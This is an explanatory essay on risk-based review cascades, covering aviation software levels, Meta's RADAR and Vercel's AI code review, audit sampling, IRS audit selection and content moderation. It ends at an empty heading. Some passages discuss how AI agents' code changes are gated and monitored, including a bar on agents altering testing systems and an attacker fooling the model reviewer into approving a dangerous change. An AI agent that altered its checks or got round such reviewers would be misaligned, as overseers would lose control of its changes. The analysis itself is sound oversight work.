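After a programmer or an AI agent changes a program, a colleague usually reads the change before it becomes part of the product. Reading every change with the same care wastes time if most of them could do little harm. Long before AI, engineers in safety-critical industries decided how thoroughly to check software based on what would happen if it failed.

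### Checking by consequence

The main standard for software in commercial aircraft, DO-178C, has five levels, from A for software whose failure could destroy the aircraft to E for software that has no effect on safety. Each level comes with a list of objectives that the developer has to meet, such as showing that the code does what the detailed requirements ask. Some objectives require *independence*, which means that the person who verifies the work can't be its author. Umer (2025), in *A Practical Implementation of Customized Scrum-Based Agile Framework in Aerospace Software Development*, describes the levels and the testing they require:

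| Level | Worst effect of a failure | Objectives | Objectives requiring independence | What the tests must cover |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | Loss of the aircraft and many deaths | 71 | 30 | Each condition within each decision |
| B | Serious or fatal injuries to a few people | 69 | 18 | Both outcomes of each decision |
| C | Much heavier workload for the crew, or physical distress | 62 | 5 | Every statement in the code |
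| D | Slight inconvenience or extra work | 26 | 2 | No set coverage |
| E | None | 0 | 0 | No set coverage |

Suppose a program sounds an alarm if the aircraft is low and its landing gear is up. At Level C, the tests must run every statement, and one test with both conditions true can do that. Level B also requires a test in which the alarm stays silent. At Level A, the tests must show that each condition can change the outcome by itself. This takes at least three tests: one with both conditions true, one with only the first true and one with only the second true.

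Level A, which covers the most dangerous software, has almost the same number of objectives as Level B, but 12 more of them require independence, meaning that people who didn't write the software do the checking.

The US aviation regulator, the FAA, allows manufacturers to show that their software is safe without using DO-178C, but those that use the standard should meet every objective for the assigned level, according to the FAA's *Airborne Software Development Assurance Using EUROCAE ED-12( ) and RTCA DO-178( )* (2017).

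DO-178C sets the level according to the software's function, whereas a cascade sets it according to how risky a particular piece of code looks. In the formula for deciding when a review is worthwhile, the DO-178C level depends on L, the loss if something goes wrong, but not on q, the chance that it will. DO-178C doesn't use a classifier, so there is no risk of one wrongly clearing flight-control code.

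However, someone can assign the wrong level. Holloway and Graydon (2018), in *Explicate ’78*, a NASA study for the FAA, point out that the level comes from a separate safety assessment. If that assessment puts software at Level D when its failure could destroy an aircraft, developers are more likely to introduce critical errors and to miss them. Holloway and Graydon also report that the experts who revised the standard mostly agreed that its objectives were necessary, but not on why, and agreed even less on why particular objectives belong at particular levels. The levels therefore rest more on professional judgment than on measurements of how many faults each objective prevents.

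Such thorough checking takes a lot of work when software changes often. Umer found that an aircraft project working in short cycles had to repeat its verification in each cycle. Large internet companies change their code thousands of times a day, and most of those changes could not injure anyone, so these companies have more reason to ask how likely each change is to cause trouble.

### Scoring the risk of each change

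Meta, which owns Facebook and Instagram, uses a *Diff Risk Score* to predict how likely a code change, or "diff", is to cause a serious incident, such as an outage. Meta first used the score during *code freezes*, periods such as holidays when the company restricts new code because fewer engineers are available to fix problems. With the score, Meta could block only the riskiest changes. Engineers whose changes were blocked could wait until the freeze ended or ask a manager for an exception.

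*Moving Faster and Reducing Risk* (Abreu, Murali and colleagues, 2024) describes how the score developed. At one stage, experts listed sensitive parts of the code, and Meta froze all changes to them, even those that only added comments. Meta then replaced the list with a statistical formula that used about a dozen facts, such as how many files a change touched, how experienced its author was and whether earlier changes to the same file had caused incidents. The formula did not account for what the new code did, so it too could flag a harmless comment in a file with a history of incidents.

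Abreu and colleagues then trained language models on past changes, each with a label for whether it had caused an incident. To score a new change, they used the probability that the model gave to the label for "caused an incident." They tested the models on 181,052 changes from 2023, of which 305, or 0.17%, had caused incidents:

| Share of changes flagged | Incidents caught by the formula | Incidents caught by the best language model |
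|---|---|---|
| 5% | 18.7% | 26.2% |
| 10% | 27.9% | 42.3% |
| 50% | 84.6% | 88.5% |

Flagging changes at random would catch 5%, 10% and 50%. The language model needed the special training to flag changes well. Without it, the model did worse than the formula.

The score has apparently improved since then. Meta's *The state of the research* (2025) credits it with helping to eliminate major code freezes. Adams, Banga and colleagues (2026), in *Automating Low-Risk Code Review at Meta*, give an example in which flagging 10% of changes catches 60% of those that cause incidents. If 0.17% of changes still cause incidents, 100,000 changes would divide like this:

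| | Changes | Changes that cause incidents | Rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Flagged | 10,000 | 102 | About 1 in 100 |
| Not flagged | 90,000 | 68 | About 1 in 1,300 |

A flagged change is 13.5 times as likely to cause an incident as an unflagged one. But 68 of the changes that cause incidents, or 40%, are among the 90% of changes that are not flagged, so reviewers who read only flagged changes would miss them.

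Whether unflagged changes need a review depends on the cost of an incident. Suppose a review takes $30 worth of an engineer's time and finds a quarter of the faults that would cause incidents. Reviewing a flagged change is then worthwhile if an incident costs more than about $12,000. For an unflagged change, the threshold is about $159,000. A company whose typical incident costs $1 million should review both groups. Reviewers can use a score this accurate to decide where to look first, but it isn't enough by itself to justify dropping review for the unflagged 90%.

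### How RADAR decides which changes skip review

Meta now drops human review for many changes because it is short of reviewers. It uses the score as one of several tests. Adams and colleagues report that in one year the amount of code per human-authored change more than doubled, and the number of changes per developer rose by 51%, mostly because of AI agents. The share of changes reviewed within 24 hours fell.

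Their system, RADAR (Risk Aware Diff Auto Review), begins by identifying who or what wrote the change, because the requirements differ:

| Author of the change | Approval or track record needed | Checks on each change |
|---|---|---|
| A program that makes a fixed, mechanical edit in many places | Approval of the program | No risk score or AI review |
| A similar program that uses a language model to write the edits | Approval of the program's setup | Risk score and AI review |
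| An AI agent following stored instructions for a routine task | A good 60-day record for those instructions | Risk score and AI review |
| A person | A suitable job and a share of on-call duty | Risk score and AI review |

A good record for the AI agent means no incidents, few reverts (removals of changes after they have been merged), few rejections by human reviewers and a minimum number of changes merged into the shared code. Meta permanently bars some instructions that have caused incidents or that target sensitive areas. It also bars instructions with certain words in their names, such as "test," so that an agent can't alter the company's testing systems without human oversight.

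A record without incidents is weaker evidence of safety than it seems. At the 2023 base rate, a set of instructions that produced 200 changes of average risk would have about a 70% chance of causing no incidents.

RADAR then applies fixed exclusions, which a low risk score can't override. It sends a change to a person if the change involves open-source code, code covered by financial reporting law or code that already needs extra reviews. For human authors, it also excludes changes that are unfinished, were previously rejected or involve certain files or phrases.

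RADAR next ranks changes by their Diff Risk Score. By default, a change by a person has to be among the safest 5%. For AI agents, the limit is the safest 20%, or the safest 50% if the instructions have a strong safety record. Parts of the company can set their own limits, and one of them effectively ignores the score for automated changes and relies on the AI review. A ranking also doesn't measure absolute risk, so if AI agents began to write more dangerous code and Meta updated the ranking to match, half of the changes would still rank among the safest 50%.

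In the AI review, a language model reads the code and sorts each edit into a category. Safe categories include removing unused code, correcting formatting and adding tests. The model also looks for signs of risk, such as bugs, security holes and large structural changes. It approves a change only if every edit falls into a safe category and the model's confidence is at least 8 out of 10. If it finds any sign of risk, the change goes to a person.

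A change has to pass every check that applies to it. Adams and colleagues don't report how often the risk score and the language model miss the same faults, so the benefit of using both is unknown.

The last two safeguards limit the damage when all the checks fail. Each set of instructions has a daily cap of between 10 and 2,000 changes, so a flawed set can produce only so many before anyone notices. Approved changes by automated authors also wait for a set period before merging, during which a person can reject them.

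If a person's change passes the checks, they can merge it immediately and a colleague reviews it afterwards. If it also meets stricter criteria, it needs no human review, though the author can always ask for one.

### Why RADAR's low incident rate proves little

By the time Adams and colleagues wrote their paper, RADAR had reviewed 535,290 changes and merged 331,720 of them. They report that RADAR's changes had one-third the revert rate and one-fiftieth the incident rate of other changes.

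These ratios don't show that human review was unnecessary, because RADAR deliberately picks changes that are unlikely to cause trouble. In the 2023 test, the half of the changes that the best language model ranked as safest contained only 11.5% of the incidents. If RADAR had handled changes from that half and people had handled the rest, RADAR's incident rate would have been between a quarter and an eighth of the rate for other changes, depending on how much of the safe half it took. Selection alone would have produced this gap, since Meta's normal process at the time included human review.

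RADAR selects even more strictly than this, since it also favors routine edits and instructions with no recent incidents. Selection might therefore explain most or all of the one-fiftieth ratio. Skipping review could even have caused unnoticed harm. If human review would have reduced the incident rate of these changes to one-hundredth of the rate for others, then skipping it doubled their incidents, and the published ratio would still be one-fiftieth.

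Adams and colleagues acknowledge that they did not assign changes to RADAR at random. Their statistical tests show that the differences are very unlikely to be due to chance, but they could still come from how changes were selected. They also calculated the rates over all the changes RADAR reviewed, including about 204,000 that it didn't merge. If none of those reached the product, the rates per merged change would be about 1.6 times as high.

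According to a footnote in the paper, experts at Meta examined every incident and apparently concluded that a human reviewer would not have caught any of them, although the wording is unclear. This evidence is more relevant because it addresses what review would have added, but it depends on the judgment of company insiders who already knew what had gone wrong.

Meta also relaxed one of RADAR's risk thresholds from the safest 25% of changes to the safest 50%. Adams and colleagues write that safety remained stable, but they cite the same overall ratios as evidence and don't give separate figures for before and after the threshold was relaxed. Code changes between the two thresholds could be noticeably riskier without affecting those ratios much.

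The claims about speed have similar problems. Adams and colleagues report that RADAR reduced the median time to finish a change by "over 330%," which is impossible, since a 100% reduction would mean changes took no time. They may mean that changes reviewed by people took 330% longer, in which case the reduction would be about 77%. They also report that the median time spent on review was 35% lower. But simple changes would probably get through faster under any system.

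A fairer test would be to take changes that RADAR is ready to approve, send a random half to human reviewers anyway, and compare the results. Incidents are so rare that the test would need a very large number of changes, but RADAR handles up to 25,000 a day.

### Vercel's staged rollout

Vercel, which sells tools for building and hosting websites, came closer to this comparison. Its *58% of PRs in our largest monorepo merge without human review* describes an experiment on the code for the company's website and customer dashboard. A "PR," or pull request, is a proposed code change. The project received more than 400 a week, and each one needed a person's approval. The average wait was 29 hours. More than half of the approvals came without a comment, and reviewers approved 18% of changes in under five minutes.

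Vercel had a language model label each change as high or low risk, at about 5 cents per assessment. The model was supposed to label changes to payments, security or infrastructure as high risk, and changes to styling, documentation or tests as low risk. It had to quote the relevant code before giving its label. Under fixed rules, any change to 100 or more files or to protected parts of the code went to a person regardless of its label.

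The company introduced the system in three stages:

1. The model labeled every change, but people still reviewed all of them. Vercel compared the labels with its own judgment and spent about three weeks improving the instructions.
2. The model posted its label and reasons on each change, and engineers could report mistakes.
3. Low-risk changes no longer needed a human reviewer.

The first stage resembles the shadow deployment Anthropic used for its probes. It reveals many of the model's mistakes while they are still harmless. It also lets a company see what reviewers find in the changes the model would clear, which is much harder to learn once review stops.

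Vercel also decided in advance to end the experiment if the revert rate rose above 5.1% (three times the usual 1.7%), if the company had to restore an earlier version of the site three times as often each week, or if engineers turned against the system. This is sensible because a team that likes its new tool may find excuses for bad results.

However, the limit on reverts was too loose to give much protection. Low-risk changes are rarely reverted under normal conditions. If the 5.1% limit applied to all changes in the project, the revert rate for unreviewed ones could have risen from about 0.4% to about 6% before the experiment had to stop. A stopping rule works better when it covers only the changes that the new system affects and compares them with similar earlier changes. Vercel also mentions a separate safety threshold of 1% for unreviewed changes, which is much more useful.

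### What happened to the unreviewed changes

Vercel merged 671 low-risk changes without review and reverted none of them. Engineers chose to have another 513 low-risk changes reviewed, and Vercel reverted 2 of those, or 0.39%.

This comparison is better than Meta's because the model had rated both groups as low risk, but changes weren't assigned to review at random. Engineers may have asked for reviews of the changes they were least sure about, which would make the reviewed group riskier. There were also only two reverts, and both would fall in the reviewed group about 19% of the time even if review made no difference. Vercel calculates that the true revert rate for unreviewed changes could be as high as 0.6%, and ruling out rarer failures would take many more changes.

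Reviewers asked for corrections to 0.9% of low-risk changes. At that rate, they would have asked for corrections to about 6 of the 671 that nobody reviewed. None of these possible faults led Vercel to revert a change, but a revert happens only if someone notices a problem, and a small security hole could go unnoticed in the code for years.

The model also mislabeled some changes. Vercel's policy was that people should always review changes affecting data integrity or security, but the model rated 7% of the data integrity changes and 8% of the security changes as low risk. Vercel states that a successful attack on the model could at worst get one low-risk change approved. That seems too optimistic, because an attacker would presumably try to get a dangerous change labeled as low risk. The system reduces this danger by never automatically approving changes from unknown authors and by still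 requiring a human reviewer for the protected parts of the code.

Vercel concludes that mandatory review "was already theater," since about half of the approvals had no comments. But a reviewer may have nothing to say about a good change, just as a careful user approves most of an AI agent's actions. Adams and colleagues note that review also encourages programmers to write better code because they know a colleague will read it. An experiment lasting weeks or months may be too short to show whether standards slip when programmers no longer expect that.

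Intercom, a customer service software company, reports similar results in *AI is approving our pull requests*. AI approves 19% of the company's changes without a human reviewer. Intercom reverted none of the more than 100 such changes in its pilot. In the first four weeks of the wider rollout, AI wrote, reviewed and merged 497 changes with no human approval. Intercom also reports that it reverted 0.53% of AI-written changes to its server code, compared with 5.39% of those written by people. That comparison is by author, not reviewer, and people may have handled the harder tasks.

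Intercom's AI reviewer does not approve large changes, which encourages engineers to split them into smaller ones that are easier to check and undo. It also traces a change's effects through the rest of the code. In one test, it flagged a one-line edit to on-screen text. Engineers first thought this was a false alarm, but the new text contradicted a rule elsewhere in the program. A system that sorts changes by type would probably have rated this edit as low risk.

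Both companies sell AI products, so they benefit from showing that AI can safely do this work, and both chose which figures to publish.

### Do reviewers do better with less to read?

The only change that caused an incident during Vercel's experiment altered how the website redirects visitors. A better first check would not have prevented the incident, because the model had correctly labeled the change high risk and a person then reviewed, approved and merged it.

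One argument for clearing low-risk changes automatically is that reviewers can spend more time on the risky ones. Vercel's reviewers went from reviewing 13 changes a week to just over 5. For large high-risk changes, the average wait for a first review fell from 24.7 hours to 9. Reviewers raised a security concern on 27.2% of high-risk changes, up from 6.3%.

Reviewers learned from the model's comments why a change was risky before they started reading it, which may explain some of that increase. It's also unclear how many of the concerns were about real faults. Because reviewers had fewer changes to read, they reached the risky ones sooner, but the share of high-risk changes they approved with hardly any scrutiny fell only from 12.4% to 11.9%.

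## How do auditors choose what to examine closely?

A large company may record millions of transactions a year, and its auditor has to judge whether the accounts are reliable without examining most of those transactions closely. Tax authorities have a similar problem with tax returns. Both have rationed expert attention for decades and now rely on software to decide where it goes.

### How much risk an auditor accepts

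Auditors of company accounts look for *material* mistakes, which are large or serious enough to matter to people who use the accounts, rather than trying to find every mistake. The Public Company Accounting Oversight Board (PCAOB), which regulates the auditors of US public companies, takes its definition of "material" from the Supreme Court. Under its *Auditing Standard No. 11*, a fact is material if a reasonable investor would probably have felt that it "significantly altered the 'total mix' of information made available."

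Small mistakes can be material if they add up, so the PCAOB requires auditors to consider uncorrected misstatements individually and together. For each account, the auditor sets a *tolerable misstatement*, the largest total error the account could contain without making the company's financial statements as a whole materially wrong.

*Audit risk* is the risk that an auditor approves accounts that are materially wrong. The PCAOB's *AS 1101* divides it into two parts. The *risk of material misstatement* is the chance that the accounts contain a material error that the company's own controls did not prevent or correct. *Detection risk* is the chance that the auditor's work fails to find such an error. Auditors often treat the relationship as a multiplication:

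Audit risk = risk of material misstatement × detection risk

If an auditor wants an audit risk of 5% and the risk of material misstatement is 50%, the detection risk can be at most 10%, because 50% × 10% = 5%. If the auditor assumes a 100% risk of misstatement, the detection risk can be at most 5%. The risk of misstatement depends on the company, so the auditor can meet the target only by doing more or better work. For example, if an account would be materially wrong only when at least 5% of its entries were wrong, the auditor would need to check 45 random entries and find no errors for a 10% detection risk, or 59 for a 5% risk.

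When audit risk is 5%, more than 5% of approved accounts can be wrong. Among 100 companies with a 50% risk of misstatement, auditors with a 10% detection risk would catch 45 of the 50 sets of bad accounts. They would approve the other 5 along with the 50 good ones, so about 9% of the accounts they approved would be wrong. The 100% figure is best understood as a cautious planning assumption, because taken literally it would mean that every set of accounts the auditor approved was wrong.

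The PCAOB's sampling standard, *AS 2315*, splits the calculation further. It separates the chance that an error arises from the chance that the company's controls miss it, and the auditor's detailed tests from broader checks, such as comparing this year's sales with the amount the auditor expected. If the company's controls would miss half of all material errors and the broader checks would miss 30% of those, the detailed tests can miss up to a third of what remains and still meet the 5% target. This assumes the highest possible risk that an error arises.

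The formula describes layered defence more than a cascade, since an error survives only if the company's controls and all the auditor's tests miss it. Like the basic formulas for two tiers, it assumes that the checks make mistakes independently. But a finance director who overrides the company's controls may also give the auditor forged documents, and so defeat several checks at once. The PCAOB warns that the formula doesn't include every factor that affects the risks.

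Auditors tier their work within an account. They examine an item individually if they can't risk leaving it to a sample, for instance because an error in that item alone could exceed the tolerable misstatement. They can then sample the rest and scale up the errors they find. In an example from *AS 2315*, an auditor samples 50 of 1,000 items and finds $3,000 of overstatements, which implies about $60,000 in the whole group. That would exceed a tolerable misstatement of $50,000.

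### When software tests every transaction

Software can now compare every invoice with its shipping record, or find every payment that a particular employee approved. According to the Securities and Exchange Commission's *Public Company Accounting Oversight Board; Notice of Filing of Proposed Rules* (2024), auditors use such tools most often on revenue, inventory, investments, expected loan losses and journal entries (the individual records in a company's books).

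Testing everything removes the risk that an unlucky sample will miss the errors, but it makes the auditor's workload harder to predict. An auditor who samples 60 invoices has 60 to examine, but with full testing the number depends on how many items the software flags, which the PCAOB notes may be "dozens or even hundreds." If a company issued 100,000 invoices and the shipping date differed from the invoice date on 0.5% of them, the auditor would have 500 mismatches to explain. Most might be harmless, such as orders packed on a Friday and shipped on a Monday.

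A test of every item can also miss errors. *AS 2315* gives the example of asking customers to confirm the debts a company has recorded. Contacting every customer on the list won't reveal debts the company left off it. Similarly, software that matches invoices with shipping records won't detect a fake sale if someone has forged both documents.

### What the US rules require for flagged items

Until recently, US standards explained how to evaluate a sample but not what to do with items that a tool picked from a whole population. PCAOB inspectors had found auditors who didn't properly evaluate flagged items or check whether the company's data were reliable. Other auditors avoided the tools because they were unsure what the rules allowed. The PCAOB therefore amended *AS 2301*, on responding to risk, and *AS 1105*, on audit evidence, in June 2024.

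*AS 2301* requires an auditor who identifies items for further investigation during detailed testing to determine whether they indicate misstatements or weaknesses in the company's controls, individually or together, so the auditor can't dismiss 500 mismatches just because each one is small. But the PCAOB doesn't require a separate investigation of each item. If many invoices differ from the payments received because exchange rates changed, the auditor may be able to examine them as a group, while unrelated items may need separate work. Some audit firms asked whether they could test only a sample of the flagged items, and the PCAOB left this to the auditor's judgment, provided that the evidence is sufficient.

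Under the amended standard, auditors who choose specific items to test must also consider whether there is a reasonable possibility that the remaining items contain a material misstatement. If there is, they must test for it. Many of the cascades in AI and software review have no comparable requirement to consider cleared cases.

The PCAOB declined to say whether an auditor can stop when software tests everything and flags nothing. It pointed out that a company's own records may need support from outside evidence, such as customers' purchase orders and payments.

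The changes to *AS 1105* deal mainly with the quality of the data. Someone at a company could alter a file from its bank before passing it to the auditor. Auditors now have to understand where such information came from and how the company handled it. The PCAOB explains that they can then test either whether anyone has modified the information or the controls that protect it. In a tiered system, altered data can distort the software's flags and mislead the person who reviews them.

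*AS 1105* allows auditors to use one procedure for two purposes only if it achieves both. For example, a tool might analyze purchases to see how much money went to new suppliers, which helps the auditor assess risk, and also match every payment with an approved order, which tests whether the expenses were real.

The SEC's *Public Company Accounting Oversight Board; Order Granting Approval of Amendments* (2024) approved the changes in August 2024. According to the PCAOB's website, they took effect for audits of fiscal years beginning on or after December 15, 2025. The CAQ (2025), which represents audit firms, had asked for another year to comply with the rule on outside information. The PCAOB (2025) kept the date but responded to questions about the rule with a policy statement on how to apply it. For companies with calendar fiscal years, the first audits under the new rules cover 2026 and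 will mostly finish in early 2027, so it is too soon to tell whether auditors are handling flagged items better.

The amendments don't specifically address AI. CalCPA, an association of California accountants, reports that the PCAOB is now asking how its standards should change to reflect AI in financial reporting.

### A British example of a tool that flags unusual transactions

*AI in audit* (2025), from the UK's audit regulator, the Financial Reporting Council (FRC), describes an imaginary audit firm that builds a tool to look for fraud in a retailer's journal entries. Auditors have traditionally searched for suspicious entries with fixed rules, such as flagging those posted at unusual times. The new tool also uses a machine learning model to find entries that differ from the rest in less obvious ways.

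The firm keeps the rules because the model identifies only what is unusual for that company. If employees consistently post transactions to the wrong accounts, the model may treat this as normal. A rule based on account combinations that experts consider suspicious can still flag those transactions.

Each rule gives a yes or no, while the model rates how unusual an entry is. The tool combines these results into a score, and auditors must investigate any entry that scores above a threshold. Failing one rule may not be enough to reach the threshold. The firm uses theory and experiments to set the weights and the threshold. In the example, the new tool usually flags about as many entries as the old method or fewer. That is weak evidence that the new tool is better, since a tool can flag fewer entries by missing more fraud.

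The example is most useful for showing how auditors can follow up on a false alarm. The tool flags some entries because their values are unusual for entries with the same description posted at that time of day. The auditors find that the values are correct, then ask why they looked unusual. They realize that the unflagged entries with the same description might be the suspicious ones. When they investigate those entries, they find that the descriptions are wrong but the transactions are genuine.

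Expert review can find mistakes among cleared cases this way, but only if the reviewer can see why the tool flagged an entry. The imaginary firm therefore requires the tool to show which features contributed most. The method also depends on luck, because the auditors looked at the cleared entries only after a related false alarm. If the tool had cleared a fraudulent entry that resembled none of the flagged ones, this method would probably not have found it.

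### The UK's guidance on generative and agentic AI

In March 2026, the FRC published guidance on tools built on language models, including agents that carry out several steps on their own. The FRC's *Generative and Agentic AI Guidance* (2026) divides the risks to audit quality into three categories:

| Risk | What goes wrong | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Deficient output | The tool produces a poor result | A summary of board minutes leaves out an important decision |
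| Misuse of output | The result is sound, but the auditor misunderstands it | An auditor takes a summary of the leases in a set of contracts for a full summary of the contracts |
| Non-compliant methodology | The firm's approved method doesn't meet auditing standards, even when people follow it correctly | A firm relies too heavily on weak evidence about every transaction |

Human review mainly reduces the risk of deficient output. The FRC advises firms to choose reviewers who know enough to recognize mistakes, and to warn those reviewers about *automation bias*, the tendency to trust a machine too readily. Reviewers may need to form their own view before comparing it with the tool's. For agents, people may also approve particular actions or check intermediate results, because an early mistake can affect every later step.

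How much review a tool needs depends on how well it performs in tests, how well staff understand it and how much the audit relies on it. For example, a language model might summarize board minutes and point out possible risks. If the auditor still has to read the minutes, the audit relies little on the tool, though it may help the auditor notice more.

In the other example, a language model reads all of a company's sales contracts and looks for signs that the company may have recorded revenue incorrectly, such as refund terms or bonuses. The system calculates a risk score for each contract, and the auditor tests those above a threshold. If the model's interpretation of a passage is uncertain, the system refers the passage to a person. Nobody checks every contract's classification, so the firm depends heavily on testing the tool before deployment.

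This second example is a true cascade, in which contracts with low scores normally get no individual review. Auditors have to watch for signs that those contracts are riskier than expected, but they look for them mainly in the high-scoring contracts. The example doesn't mention testing a random sample of low-scoring contracts, which would provide more direct evidence. Auditors also can't extrapolate from the errors in high-scoring contracts to the whole population, as they could with a random sample, because the tool selects contracts that are more likely to contain errors.

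The FRC accepts that a firm may reasonably use a tool that sometimes makes mistakes if the tool leaves the overall audit risk lower than the alternatives would. This applies the audit risk model to AI, although the FRC expects firms to rely on professional judgment because they often can't measure the risks precisely.

The FRC's *Innovative new guidance supports audit firm adoption of emerging AI technologies* (2026) states that "the human auditor is always accountable" for the quality of the audit, so a firm can't excuse a missed fraud by blaming its software. Accountability gives firms a reason to test their tools carefully, but it doesn't help an individual auditor notice an error in a contract that the tool never selected. The FRC also notes that it did not write the guidance in response to known problems with audit quality. The examples in the guidance illustrate good practice and are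 not evidence that the tools work.

### How the IRS chooses tax returns

The US Internal Revenue Service (IRS) receives around 150 million individual tax returns a year and audits well under 1% of them. One of its main tools for choosing them is the Discriminant Function (DIF) score, which it has used since 1969. It estimates how likely an audit is to change the amount of tax owed, based on the results of earlier audits of similar returns. A separate score is based on signs of unreported income. Employees then screen the highest-scoring returns and decide which to audit and which items to question. The agency keeps the formulas secret so that people can't adjust their returns to avoid an audit.

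The IRS also selects returns in other ways, such as comparing them with information from employers and banks. For the Earned Income Tax Credit (EITC), a benefit for workers with low or moderate incomes, it relies heavily on a system that uses rules, scores and data from other agencies to check claims, including whether a child qualifies. It conducts most EITC audits by mail.

If the IRS updated its scores using only the returns it had chosen to audit, it would learn very little about the kinds of returns it didn't already suspect. A new form of tax evasion could spread among low-scoring returns without affecting the scores. To avoid this, the IRS audits a random sample of returns through its National Research Program. The program began with about 46,000 returns from the 2001 tax year and later moved to smaller annual samples. The sample overrepresents some kinds of returns, such as those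 with high incomes, and researchers adjust for this when they calculate national figures.

The IRS uses the results of its random audits to update the scores it gives returns and to estimate how much tax people fail to pay. Unlike the random audits in other tiered systems, these cover returns with both high and low scores. Some people who filed correctly therefore have to go through an audit. The results are also imperfect because examiners miss some unreported income.

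### Racial disparity in tax audits

In *Measuring and Mitigating Racial Disparities in Tax Audits*, Elzayn, Smith and colleagues (2025) found that Black taxpayers were 2.9 to 4.7 times as likely to be audited as other taxpayers, even though the IRS doesn't ask taxpayers about their race or use race to select returns. The team, which included university and US Treasury researchers, analyzed about 148 million returns and 780,000 audits, mainly for the 2014 tax year.

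Because the tax data didn't include race, the researchers estimated the probability that each taxpayer was Black from their first name, surname and neighborhood. Errors in these estimates can be related to who gets audited, so the researchers used two statistical methods that, under certain assumptions, give lower and upper limits for the true disparity. They checked the assumptions using North Carolina voter records, which include self-reported race. The width of the range, from 2.9 to 4.7, reflects the uncertainty about race, but even the lower figure is a large difference.

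Most of the disparity came from audits of people who claimed the EITC, mainly because the IRS audited Black claimants at a much higher rate than other claimants. Black taxpayers are also more likely to claim the credit, and the IRS audited claimants more often than most other taxpayers, but this explained only a small part of the gap.

Elzayn and colleagues tested whether Black claimants were audited more often because they owed more unpaid tax. They used the National Research Program's random audits, which show how much tax people underreported whether or not their returns looked suspicious, to simulate different ways of choosing EITC returns to audit. When the aim was to find as much underreported tax as possible, the simulated system did not audit Black taxpayers at a higher rate than others.

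### How the choice of target creates a gap

Black taxpayers' audit rate tended to rise when the researchers set the system to minimize the *no-change rate*, the share of audits that find nothing to correct. It also tended to rise when they set the system to detect only wrongly claimed refundable credits, which can pay people more than they owe in tax, instead of all underreported tax. Limiting the number of complex returns audited, such as those with business income, had a similar effect.

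An invented example shows how this can happen without any information about race. Suppose there are 1,000 simple returns and 1,000 complex ones, and the tax authority can audit 100. Black taxpayers filed 30% of the simple returns and 10% of the complex ones. A simple return has a 70% chance of containing an error, and the average error is worth $1,500. A complex return has a 40% chance, but the average error is worth $6,000.

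| | Score predicts the chance of an error | Score predicts the amount of unpaid tax |
|---|---|---|
| Returns audited | 100 simple | 100 complex |
| Audits that find an error | 70 | 40 |
| Unpaid tax found | $105,000 | $240,000 |
| Audit rate for Black taxpayers | 7.5% | 2.5% |
| Audit rate for other taxpayers | 4.4% | 5.6% |

Both scores are perfectly accurate in this example and ignore race, so the difference comes entirely from what they predict. An agency that judged its auditors by how often they found an error would prefer the left-hand column, even though it brings in less than half as much money. Ranking cases by their chance of harm is the same mistake when the losses differ between cases.

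Audit costs also matter. In the example, the simple returns would be the better choice if each complex audit cost over $1,350 more than a simple one. Real audits of business income take more work than letters about a child's eligibility, so an agency with a small budget has a reason to prefer simple cases. Elzayn and colleagues' simulations show that the IRS could have tried to collect unpaid tax from people who claim the credit without creating a large gap. They don't settle how the IRS should weigh audit costs. They also don't reproduce the agency's actual selection system, so they can't show exactly how much of the real gap each choice caused.

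The researchers first released their findings in January 2023. In May, IRS Commissioner Daniel Werfel wrote to the Senate that the agency's initial research supported the conclusion that Black taxpayers may be audited more often than their share of the population would suggest. In September, he announced that the IRS would substantially reduce mail audits focused on the EITC and certain other credits. The agency also planned to test changes to how it selects EITC returns for audit.

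Reducing the number of these audits means that fewer Black taxpayers go through one unnecessarily. But if the IRS halved everyone's chance of an audit, Black claimants would still be more likely to be audited than other claimants, by the same ratio. To lower that ratio, the agency has to choose different returns, so the changes to selection matter more than the cut in numbers.

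## How do social platforms divide posts between machines and moderators?

Social platforms have much less time than auditors or tax authorities to choose what to examine. A tax return can wait for months, but a post may reach most of its audience within a day or two. A platform also has to decide whether to hide a suspicious post until someone reviews it. The post may do harm if it stays visible, but a harmless post may lose most of its audience while it is hidden.

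### From upload to appeal

The check that takes the least work compares each upload with material that people have already judged illegal or banned, such as images of child sexual abuse. Software converts a picture or video into a short code, called a *hash*, and looks for it in a list of hashes from the known material. Some hashes barely change when someone crops or resizes a picture, so the software can also match altered copies. Matching can't detect new material, and one wrong entry in the list could cause the software to remove every copy of an innocent picture.

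Platforms use classifiers for material that isn't on a list. Each classifier estimates how likely a post is to break a particular rule. Very high scores can lead to automatic removal and middling ones to human review, as in TikTok's system for videos.

Users' reports can also send a post to review after the classifiers have let it through. In January 2025, Meta decided to concentrate its automated searches on illegal content and severe violations. It has since relied more on user reports to find less severe violations, according to its *Integrity Reports, First Quarter 2025* (2025), so the first check on those posts often comes from another user.

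Meta uses language models to remove posts from the human review queue when it is sure they break no rules, according to EMARKETER's *Meta’s content moderation pullback cuts takedown errors, removals*. This gives reviewers more time for likely violations, but it also adds another point at which the system can wrongly clear a harmful post.

General reviewers, many of whom work for outside contractors, do most of the human review by applying written rules. Harder cases can go to specialists. The Oversight Board's *Policy advisory opinion on Meta's cross-check program* describes two such groups at Meta. Regional teams know the local language and context, while an Early Response Team can apply rules that require more information and make exceptions, such as leaving up a rule-breaking post that the public has an interest in seeing. If Meta removes a post, the user can usually appeal.

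### Which posts go first

If reviewers took posts in order of arrival, dangerous ones would wait behind spam. Platforms therefore rank posts by how severe the possible violation is, how many people are likely to see the post and how likely it is to break the rules. Multiplying these together gives the expected harm, as in the formula for deciding which cases to send to an expert. Here is an invented example, with harm measured in arbitrary points:

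| Post | Chance that it breaks the rules | Expected views before review | Harm per 1,000 views | Expected harm |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Possible threat from a popular account | 30% | 200,000 | 10 | 600 |
| Probable spam from a popular account | 80% | 200,000 | 1 | 160 |
| Possible threat from a small account | 30% | 500 | 10 | 1.5 |

The threat from the popular account rightly goes first, but the spam goes ahead of the other threat. That is a mistake if the threat is real, because it can do serious harm even if only its target reads it. A platform therefore needs some rules based on severity alone. The Oversight Board examined Meta's queue for posts by high-profile users, in which Meta placed possible hate speech ahead of possible spam. Meta's target for the first extra review ranged from 12 to 120 hours, depending on severity.

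The ranking changes when review is meant to prevent wrongful removals. Meta's *cross-check ranker* algorithm looks for posts that need a second review before Meta acts against them. It considers how sensitive or popular the topic is, how severe the penalty would be, how likely the first decision is to be wrong, how many people the post will probably reach and how sensitive the account is. A large expected audience moves a post up the queue because removing it by mistake would affect more people. But these posts stay visible while they wait, so a large audience also means more harm if the first decision was right.

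### Why Meta wanted a second check

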